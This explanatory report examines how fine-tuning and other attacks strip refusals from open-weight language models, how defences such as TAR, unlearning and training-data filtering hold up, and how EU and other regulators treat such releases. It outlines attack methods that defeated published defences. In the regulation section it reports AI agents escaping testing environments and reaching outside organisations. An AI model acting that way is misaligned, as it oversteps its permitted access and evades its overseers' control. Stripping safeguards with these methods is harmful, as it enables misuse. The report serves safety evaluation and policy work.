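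The attacks became more reliable when Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' own training software with a standard, widely used package. Against TAR, they also raised the learning rate more gradually at the start and lowered it towards the end, which recovered most of the lost accuracy every time. TAR had been causing enormous weight updates in the first few training steps, which ruined the attacker's copy of the model, and raising the learning rate more gradually prevented those updates. Tamirisa's team had chosen its loss function to avoid a defence that worked only at the start of an attack, but the finished model still seems to have depended on such a defence.

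The developers' use of averages hid part of the problem. A later version of the TAR study averaged results over 28 attacks, 20 of which fine-tuned the model on the same biology dataset with different settings. Only two of the 28 used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, and both largely broke the defence. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model scoring 27% and two raise its score to 65%. The average is just under 30%, which makes the defence look successful even though an attacker would use one of the two attacks that worked.

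Qi and colleagues also found more damage to ordinary abilities than the original tests had shown. TAR's developers had released a second version that no longer gave better answers in chat format. It scored 55.0% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, compared with 65.7% for the undefended model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the score fell from 74.4% to 4.8% because the model often wrote nonsense, as it also did when asked harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" On one test of harmful requests unrelated to weapons, it complied 18.8% of the time, up from 4.3% before the defence.

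### Later tests by outsiders

Casper and colleagues describe a similar gap across the field. Developers often report that a defence withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but in tests by outside teams, the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps. Steps and examples are different units, since 300 steps with 32 examples each would use 9,600 examples. The figures for TAR are more directly comparable because both are in steps. Its developers eventually claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the attacks that broke it took 1,000.

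For TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models of about 8 billion parameters. None reliably withstood full-strength attacks. They also tested the TAR refusal model published by the method's developers. TAR lowered the model's worst harmfulness score by 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale, but even before any attack, the model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended version. About 8 points of that loss came from answers that were not in the requested format.

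Some defences did better against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, the post-attack harmfulness score fell from 0.56 to 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.41 for Llama-3-8B. An attacker who has the weights has no reason to dilute the harmful data like this, but such a defence might still prevent some accidental loss of refusals in ordinary fine-tuning.

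Attackers may not need to fine-tune the model. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that methods requiring no training raised the success rate of harmful requests against TAR and a second defence from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

### Removing knowledge after training

Unlearning is meant to remove knowledge that a model already has. RMU, which Tamirisa's team used for comparison, trains the model so that text on a forbidden subject produces meaningless internal activity, while it processes other text as before. A developer can apply RMU after tests reveal a dangerous skill, without training a new model from scratch.

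Safeguards are hard to make durable because the hazardous knowledge usually seems to stay in the weights. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if a model had lost some knowledge, training it on unrelated data shouldn't bring that knowledge back. TAR, which starts with a form of unlearning, failed this check. Its WMDP-Bio accuracy largely recovered after training on text that its developers had selected as safe for the model to keep. Training a RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that training on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capability in a model treated with RMU.

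A November 2026 study from the AI company Reflection, *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, shows why unlearning is hard to improve. The researchers wanted to remove one skill, leave similar skills intact and make the removal last. They used harmless skills, such as programming in Perl, as stand-ins for dangerous ones, and tested each model by running the programs it wrote.

In all five attempts, they removed much of Qwen3-8B's Perl ability by editing only one of its 36 layers, without measurably damaging its Python or Bash ability. But fine-tuning on just eight examples then restored at least half of the lost ability every time.

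The gentle edit was easy to reverse, but editing all the layers caused a different problem because its effects were hard to control. In one run, the share of Perl problems the model solved fell from 45.5% to 11.4% within six training steps, which left almost no room to stop at the right moment. In further runs, the model often got worse at Bash before the researchers had removed enough of its Perl ability.

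Unlearning can also look more complete than it is. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse questions about capitals and other places, and it refused all 159 test questions. But when they asked it to judge possible answers generated by a smaller model, it picked the correct answer 91% of the time when that answer was among them, compared with 96% for the original model.

Newer methods may do better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites recovery rates above 88% for earlier methods and proposes one that left a model with markedly less hacking knowledge after an attack. However, this result comes from the method's developers, and TAR also looked strong until outsiders tested it.

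### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data instead of trying to remove the knowledge later. An attacker then has to teach the model that material rather than just uncover it.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and differed mainly in which texts the researchers had filtered out in trying to remove material related to biological threats.

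The filter had two stages. A keyword search looked for terms common in a collection of about 24,000 sensitive biology documents. It cleared more than 90% of the training documents without further checks. A small language model, trained on examples labelled by experts, could then classify the flagged documents as ones to keep or remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the main model.

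In the strongest version, the researchers skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part that used higher-quality text. Another version used the second stage for the final part and removed only 5.0% of the documents there.

The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the post-training defences used for comparison. The filtered models also showed no measured loss of ability outside biology. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore their missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

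This is the strongest published result for tamper resistance, but the attack still took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips. At $3 per chip-hour, that costs roughly $100, so a group with $20,000 for computing could afford nearly 200 such runs, if it could find enough useful text to train on.

The models were also far less capable than frontier models. Even the unfiltered one scored only about 50% on WMDP-Bio, where always picking the longest answer scores 46%. The researchers therefore relied on versions of the test that left out easily guessed questions or used a different format.

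No outside test of comparable scale has confirmed the result. TamperBench covers only defences based on refusals. The closest check is *DETER* (2026), which studied models of up to about 1 billion parameters and used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. In the largest model, training on only 0.1 million tokens of medical papers undid the effect of filtering, as measured by how well the model predicted medical text. Adding a method that suppressed the subject throughout pre-training raised the number of tokens needed to 2.09 million, which the researchers still considered small.

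That is far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien's models withstood, but the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, without learning enough facts to answer hard questions. A claim of tamper resistance can therefore depend heavily on what counts as recovery.

### Why filtering seemed to do little for gpt-oss

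OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, it reused filters built for GPT-4o to remove hazardous material, and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. To see whether the reduction mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full amount. They trained both models not to refuse. The two performed about equally well on biology tests, so the reduction had no substantial effect.

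The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI filtered less thoroughly. If 200 documents in a training set explain a technique, removing half still leaves 100 to learn from. O'Brien's strongest filter removed every document with enough suspicious terms, including many harmless documents.

Casper and colleagues conclude from the available studies that filtering works better for entire fields of science than for niche topics or for tendencies such as toxicity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion. A model trained on a wide range of microbiology texts might be able to infer some of what a narrow filter removed.

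Larger models may also need stricter filters because they can learn from fewer examples, but Casper and colleagues consider this an open question. Some of OpenAI's tests involved finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which takes reasoning as well as memory, so a capable model might still reason its way to an answer without the facts a filter removed.

O'Brien's experiment was also better controlled than OpenAI's. O'Brien's team trained models that were nearly identical apart from the filtering, while OpenAI compared two separate products, which may have differed in other ways that hid an effect. OpenAI also didn't publish enough about what it removed for outsiders to tell which explanation is right. The gpt-oss result shows that some filtering achieves little, but it doesn't rule out that other filtering could work.

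Stricter filtering has drawbacks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes experiments with training data as expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. A developer may discover a gap in the filter only after training has finished, and fixing it could mean starting again. Filtering is harder still when dangerous and useful knowledge overlap. Removing material on hacking, for example, could deprive a model of skills that defenders need.

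Dangerous passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes only those passages, which preserves more useful material. O'Brien's team supplemented filtering by training the model on false information about biological threats. This didn't clearly improve on filtering alone, and often increased the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts taught the models to recognise patterns in the test questions.

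### Using knowledge the model doesn't have

A model trained on filtered data can still answer questions about the missing facts if a document in its prompt supplies them. To do so, it needs to understand language and connect the question to the relevant passage. Developers want to keep those general skills, so they don't filter them out.

O'Brien and colleagues measured this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the abstract, which contained the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book version.

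Circuit breaking helped here because it interferes with how the model processes text on the subject, whatever its source. Models with both defences resisted answering even when given the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts, every combination of defences failed, because fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking and the abstracts supplied the information the filter had excluded.

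The open-book test makes the attacker's work look easier than it would usually be. The researchers wrote the questions so that a non-expert could answer them given the abstract. A real attacker would have to find the right papers, notice what they leave out and combine them into a working procedure. O'Brien's team also points out that a person who can find the documents could read them without a model.

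How much this protects against real misuse depends on whether a model needs to know a subject to research it well. Human experts search more effectively in their own field than novices do. Casper and colleagues expect the same may be true of models, but they knew of no direct test in large models. Web browsing was one of the main sources of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, so a test without browsing could seriously understate what a filtered model can do.

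### What a claim of tamper resistance should state

No lock or safe resists every burglar, and buyers don't expect it to. Qi and colleagues give the example of a safe with a TL-15 rating, which means that it can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model should be just as specific. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* offers a formula that can serve as a template:

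loss of ordinary ability ≤ ε

and

max score(a, f) ≤ τ, over all attacks a within budget B and all question formats f

The score measures the dangerous capability that remains after an attack. The formula requires that R(B), which a malicious fine-tuning test tries to estimate, be no higher than τ, and that the defence do no more damage than ε. A developer who publishes only a low score after an attack leaves out most of what the formula specifies.

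The description of the attacks should cover the methods, settings, number of repeats and worst result, not just the average. At least one attack should target the weak points of the defence being tested, as the gentler start did with TAR. The attacks should also vary, because resistance to one method may not carry over to another. In one of the Reflection experiments, models trained to withstand direct edits to their weights still refused at least 89% of the time after such edits, but all of them lost their refusals within eight steps of fine-tuning.

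Testers should also use several question formats and run the model in the form people will use. Developers often train a model's weights at higher precision than they release them, and rounding can erase very small changes. In the gentlest attack on the Perl model, 82% of the recovered skill disappeared when the researchers switched to the less precise format. With larger training steps, almost all of it remained. A tester who tried only the gentlest attack could have mistaken the rounding effect for a successful defence.

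The budget should include the number of steps and tokens, the computing cost and the data the attacker needed, since the number of steps alone is a poor guide to the resources an attack requires.

Anyone who claims that a safeguard survives fine-tuning should say who ran the tests and whether the testers helped build the defence. Developers know their method best, but they can overlook an attack they didn't design for. Publishing the defended model helps, since the release of TAR and RepNoise allowed others to find their faults.

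Finally, the developer should report ordinary abilities across a wide range of tasks, including harmless questions close to the restricted subject. TAR's moderate loss on MMLU did not reveal that the model could barely do school mathematics.

For the filtered models from O'Brien's team, a claim along these lines might look like this:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Capability restricted | Knowledge related to biological threats, measured with WMDP-Bio |
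| Attacks | Four fine-tuning runs on biology papers, two of them parameter-efficient; fine-tuning on unrelated text; attacks on the model's internal activity |
| Budget | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, about 34 chip-hours per run |
| Testers | The developers of the defence |
| Ordinary ability | No overall loss found on general knowledge, common sense and reading tests |
| Known failures | Answers questions when given the relevant text; some attacks on internal activity worked in the multiple-choice format |

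The claim covers only those models. A company that filters the data for a model a hundred times larger can cite the study as a reason to expect some resistance, but it would have to attack its own model to measure how much.

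## How do regulators treat releases whose safeguards can be stripped?

The European Commission can question and fine an open-weight provider and test its model, but it can't retrieve weights that people have already copied. So far it has used only its power to request information, and the incidents it is known to have asked about involved closed models. Outside the EU, the main laws and guidelines on advanced AI are either voluntary or don't expressly require tests on modified weights.

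### What the Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate their models, request changes and impose fines.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can ask a provider for the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. Its AI Office could therefore ask an open-weight provider whether it fine-tuned the model as a test, what data and budget it used, and how the model scored with its refusals removed. The Commission can fine a provider merely for giving an incomplete or misleading answer.

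Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do so to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it, or when the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

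*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets evaluators demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the servers that host it. That access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. The regulation doesn't mention fine-tuning or open-weight releases, but an evaluator who holds the weights would be able to fine-tune them.

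The AI Office can download a published model's weights, but it would still need the provider's help to obtain a helpful-only version or find out what the provider filtered from the training data.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a representative in the EU;
- mitigation measures, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk;
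- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply with such a request. But the first item omits Article 55, so the Commission can't use it to make a provider run a fine-tuning test it has skipped. The Commission would instead have to run its own evaluation and then request mitigation, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

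The provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make those commitments binding. For example, an open-weight provider might offer to keep its next model on its own servers until outside experts have tested a version without refusals.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. Article 101 requires the Commission to take into account the provider's commitments, including any made under a code of practice, when it sets the fine.

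### Which powers still work after publication

| Power | Hosted model | Open-weight model that people have copied |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Works | Works |
| Evaluate the model | Works, with access from the provider | Works, and the AI Office already has access to the released weights |
| Request mitigation | The provider can change the model for every user | The provider can change only later versions and its own services |
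| Restrict, withdraw or recall | The provider can end access | The provider can end official downloads, but existing copies keep working |
| Fine | Punishes and deters | Punishes and deters, but doesn't make the copies safer |

After a model's weights are published, regulators can still investigate and punish its provider, but they mostly can't reduce the danger. In September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as a measure to get the system returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider can't make any of these happen to a copy on somebody else's computer.

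A withdrawal could still lead a bank or hospital to stop using the model for legal reasons, but these users don't pose the danger.

The Commission has one power that could prevent copying. Under the implementing regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It must first make an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act, and the case must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

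The Commission has to use this power on an open-weight model before the weights are public, so it needs to know about the danger before then. Article 52 requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the systemic-risk condition, or of learning that it will. The notice can arrive before release, but it doesn't have to include results from any dangerous-capability test.

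A staged release gives the Commission more time to intervene before the weights are public than a release that includes them on the first day. Mistral launched Large 4 through its API three weeks before publishing the weights. In that time, the AI Office could have asked for test results and, if they were alarming, tried to stop publication.

The Commission might also struggle to show a breach before a model's first release. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal commentary on a Chinese business site, argues that the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market, so how far they cover earlier testing is open to dispute. However, a power to keep models off the market would have little purpose if no breach could occur until they were on it. The objection also doesn't apply when a company publishes the weights of a model it already offers through an API in the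 EU, because that model is already on the market.

The AI Office can't test every model before release either. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission will usually depend on the provider's own tests to learn about a danger in time to prevent it.

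The prospect of a fine, even years after release, can give providers a reason to run those tests. The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine. Formal steps such as an information request restart that period, up to a total of ten years, excluding time spent in court. If outsiders discovered in 2029 that a cheap fine-tuning run makes a 2026 model dangerous, the Commission could still ask what the provider tested in 2026 and fine it if the tests fell short of the law.

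### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests two days later. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she described questions about how developers protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

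The questions about theft and monitoring make little sense for weights that are already public. Access for outside evaluators still matters, because a developer may hold versions it hasn't published. Virkkunen's account suggests that the Commission was thinking mainly of hosted models, though the full questions to each company aren't public.

The information requests reported in October concerned lab incidents, not releases whose safeguards can be stripped. During the summer, an OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the European Commission had demanded information from both companies. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation and raised the question of whether the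 EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, the AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission later asked for more information on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

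Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

These cases could affect open-weight developers indirectly. If the Commission decides that Article 55 covers risk assessment during internal research, it could examine an open-weight provider's tests before release. Otherwise, it will have less opportunity to intervene before the weights are public.

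### Has the Commission questioned an open-weight release?

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly named any open-weight release as the subject of a request or investigation. That includes releases by Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.AI and Moonshot AI.

The Commission hasn't published the list of companies that received the August requests, so it may have questioned an open-weight developer privately. Virkkunen said only that the requests went to some developers of the most advanced models. Meta and Mistral, which have both published open-weight models, were among the companies that didn't immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

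In October, Chang (2026) reported in *EU eyes AI defense as it tests China's open-weight models* that the EU has also been testing Chinese open-weight models to learn what they can do. Chang describes the testing as part of the EU's response to cybersecurity threats, not as enforcement of the AI Act. The tests could still give European officials direct evidence about models whose developers publish few safety tests.

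The EU's powers apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Collecting a fine from a company with no European business would be harder, but some Chinese developers have European customers to lose. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) reports that the German manufacturer Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-design software. An order restricting a model would matter to such a customer, even if it had no effect on anonymous downloads.

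Official guidance gives open-weight providers little help in deciding how to test. The Commission's guidelines on modified models explain when a modifier becomes a provider, but not which attacks the original provider should try. The implementing regulation sets rules for the Commission's own evaluations. The voluntary Code of Practice is the main EU document that names fine-tuning attacks as a form of adversarial pressure.

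Technical standards could eventually clarify what testing would satisfy Article 55. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply with the Article 55 duties the standard covers. But the Commission's 2023 request to the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, concerned high-risk AI systems, and the drafts written under it don't set a fine-tuning test for Article 55. A future standard could specify the types of attack, the attacker's budget and the number of repeated runs, but it would need frequent revision because new research would soon make a fixed list of attacks outdated.

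### The United States

US federal guidance comes closest to recommending malicious fine-tuning tests, but it doesn't bind developers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The draft advises developers to consider how attackers might get around safeguards, including by fine-tuning, and how little developers can do to reverse a release of weights. It also recommends comparing the risk with what attackers can already do using other tools.

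In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Because the testers used only prompts, the results show that R1-0528 was easy to misuse as released, but not how the American models would have compared if someone had been able to retrain them.

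California's SB 53, a binding law in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

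SB 53 doesn't mention the removal of safeguards or require tests on modified weights. But it defines deployment to include making a model available to others for modification, so an open-weight release counts as deployment. Under the law, a large developer must run fine-tuning tests only if its framework promises them.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, was much more explicit. It would have required developers to explain how their testing addressed the possibility that people would use post-training modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards, to cause critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the settings in which people use them.

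New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required a testing procedure that considered whether a model could "be modified" in ways that increased the risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that largely replaced it with rules modelled on California's. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, doesn't expressly require fine-tuning tests.

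Both states considered language that would have made the duty clearer, then adopted laws without it. As a result, the general wording on risk assessment in either law offers little support for a duty to run fine-tuning tests. The omission doesn't prove that the states rejected those tests in particular, because the changes also removed many other requirements.

Huxiu also points to a law Illinois passed in July 2026 that requires large developers to have annual third-party audits. An auditor could check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, but the audit alone wouldn't determine which tests the developer should promise.

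### The United Kingdom and China

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studies the removal of safeguards more directly than most regulators do, but it is a research body and can't compel developers to test anything. Its staff helped run the *Deep Ignorance* experiments on filtered training data, and it supplied the private prompt attack used by Che and colleagues.

In its 2025 principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, AISI asks developers to state what a safeguard should prevent and which attackers it should withstand, then gather evidence that it does. A developer who applied this approach to refusals in published weights would naturally test them with a fine-tuning attack. Developers are not legally required to follow the principles.

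China has both binding rules and voluntary guidance. Its 2023 measures on generative AI bind companies that offer services to the public in mainland China. Under a related technical document, providers are to check that a model refuses at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse. A model could pass this check and still stop refusing such questions after an hour of fine-tuning.

The *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, warns that flaws in open models can spread to products built on them and that criminals can use open models to train malicious ones. The framework is voluntary and doesn't require developers to simulate such training before release.

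| Regime | Binding? | Mentions removal of safeguards? | Requires tests on modified weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, in recital 110 | Not expressly; the meaning of Article 55 is disputed |
| NIST draft guidance | No | Yes | No, but it advises developers to consider fine-tuning |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No | No, unless the developer's own framework promises them |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | Not expressly |
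| AISI's research and principles | No | Yes | No |
| China's framework | No | It warns of malicious models trained from open ones | No |

A provider that releases the same weights worldwide can't rely on another country's rules to settle what the EU requires. These texts show that governments know safeguards can be removed, which makes it harder for a provider to call the removal unforeseeable, but they don't show international agreement that developers must test for it by fine-tuning.

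### Would testing duties suppress open releases?

Critics of such duties fear that developers will stop publishing weights. That would be a substantial loss, because open models let people run AI on their own computers, adapt it without asking permission and study it closely. Much of the research on tamper resistance would have been impossible without public weights.

European companies also have commercial reasons to use open models. Huxiu reports that the company Lindy cut its running costs by about 95% when it moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4, and that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% with DeepSeek V3. These two examples were probably chosen because the savings were large. Huxiu also reports that American export controls briefly took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline worldwide in June 2026. A company running downloaded weights on its own hardware wouldn't have lost access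 in that way.

The cost of anti-refusal training is unlikely to deter a company that can afford to train a systemic-risk model. The test result is a more serious worry. If it shows that a model gives dangerous help without its refusals, the developer has created a record that the Commission can demand. The developer might then prefer to offer the model only through an API, or not in Europe at all.

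In 2024, Meta began withholding open multimodal models, which process images as well as text, from Europe, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its licence for Llama 4 excludes companies and individuals based in the EU from its multimodal models. Meta's main concern in 2024 was reportedly data protection law, so the example shows that legal uncertainty can keep open models out of Europe, but not that testing duties have done so.

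A badly designed rule could come close to banning open-weight releases of systemic-risk models. If the Commission treated removable refusals as an unacceptable risk in themselves, no provider could publish such a model's weights, even if the model could give little help with weapons or hacking. A closed model with the same abilities could stay on the market because its provider controls the filters and user accounts.

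The usual reply is that a duty to test doesn't prohibit release. Article 55 doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, and a provider can publish a model even if its refusals fail, as long as the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI did roughly this with gpt-oss. The test can then help the provider defend its decision to publish.

Testing can also protect open releases from overly broad rules. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reviewed open-weight models and found too little evidence to justify restricting them. It recommended that the government collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew. Without tests on modified weights, a worried regulator would have to rely on rough proxies such as training computation, and might restrict many harmless models along with a few dangerous ones.

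The reply is right about the duty itself but understates what can follow. A bad result could lead to an evaluation, a request for mitigation or an order to keep the weights off the market. For some models near the danger limit, a test will prevent release. That is a good outcome if the model is dangerous, but the public needlessly loses a useful model if the tests exaggerate the danger, for instance because harmless quiz questions are a poor guide to laboratory skill.

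There is little evidence so far about which effect is larger. Mistral, Moonshot AI and Amazon have all published the weights of major new models since enforcement began in August 2026, which counts against the prediction that open releases would collapse immediately. But the Commission hasn't publicly enforced Article 55 against an open-weight model, so developers may not yet be acting as if it will.

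Critics and supporters of enforcement want different things from the AI Office, but both have reason to want clearer expectations. The open letter that Uuk describes, from The Future Society, CeSIA, Pour Demain and others, urges EU leaders to use every stage of enforcement, up to market removal and fines. It also asks the EU to build the capacity to check providers' claims, because the most demanding duties currently rely on providers' own reports. A developer deciding whether to publish weights would benefit from knowing how those checks will work, which attacks the AI Office expects developers to test, and how dangerous a model must be with its refusals removed before the Commission will object.
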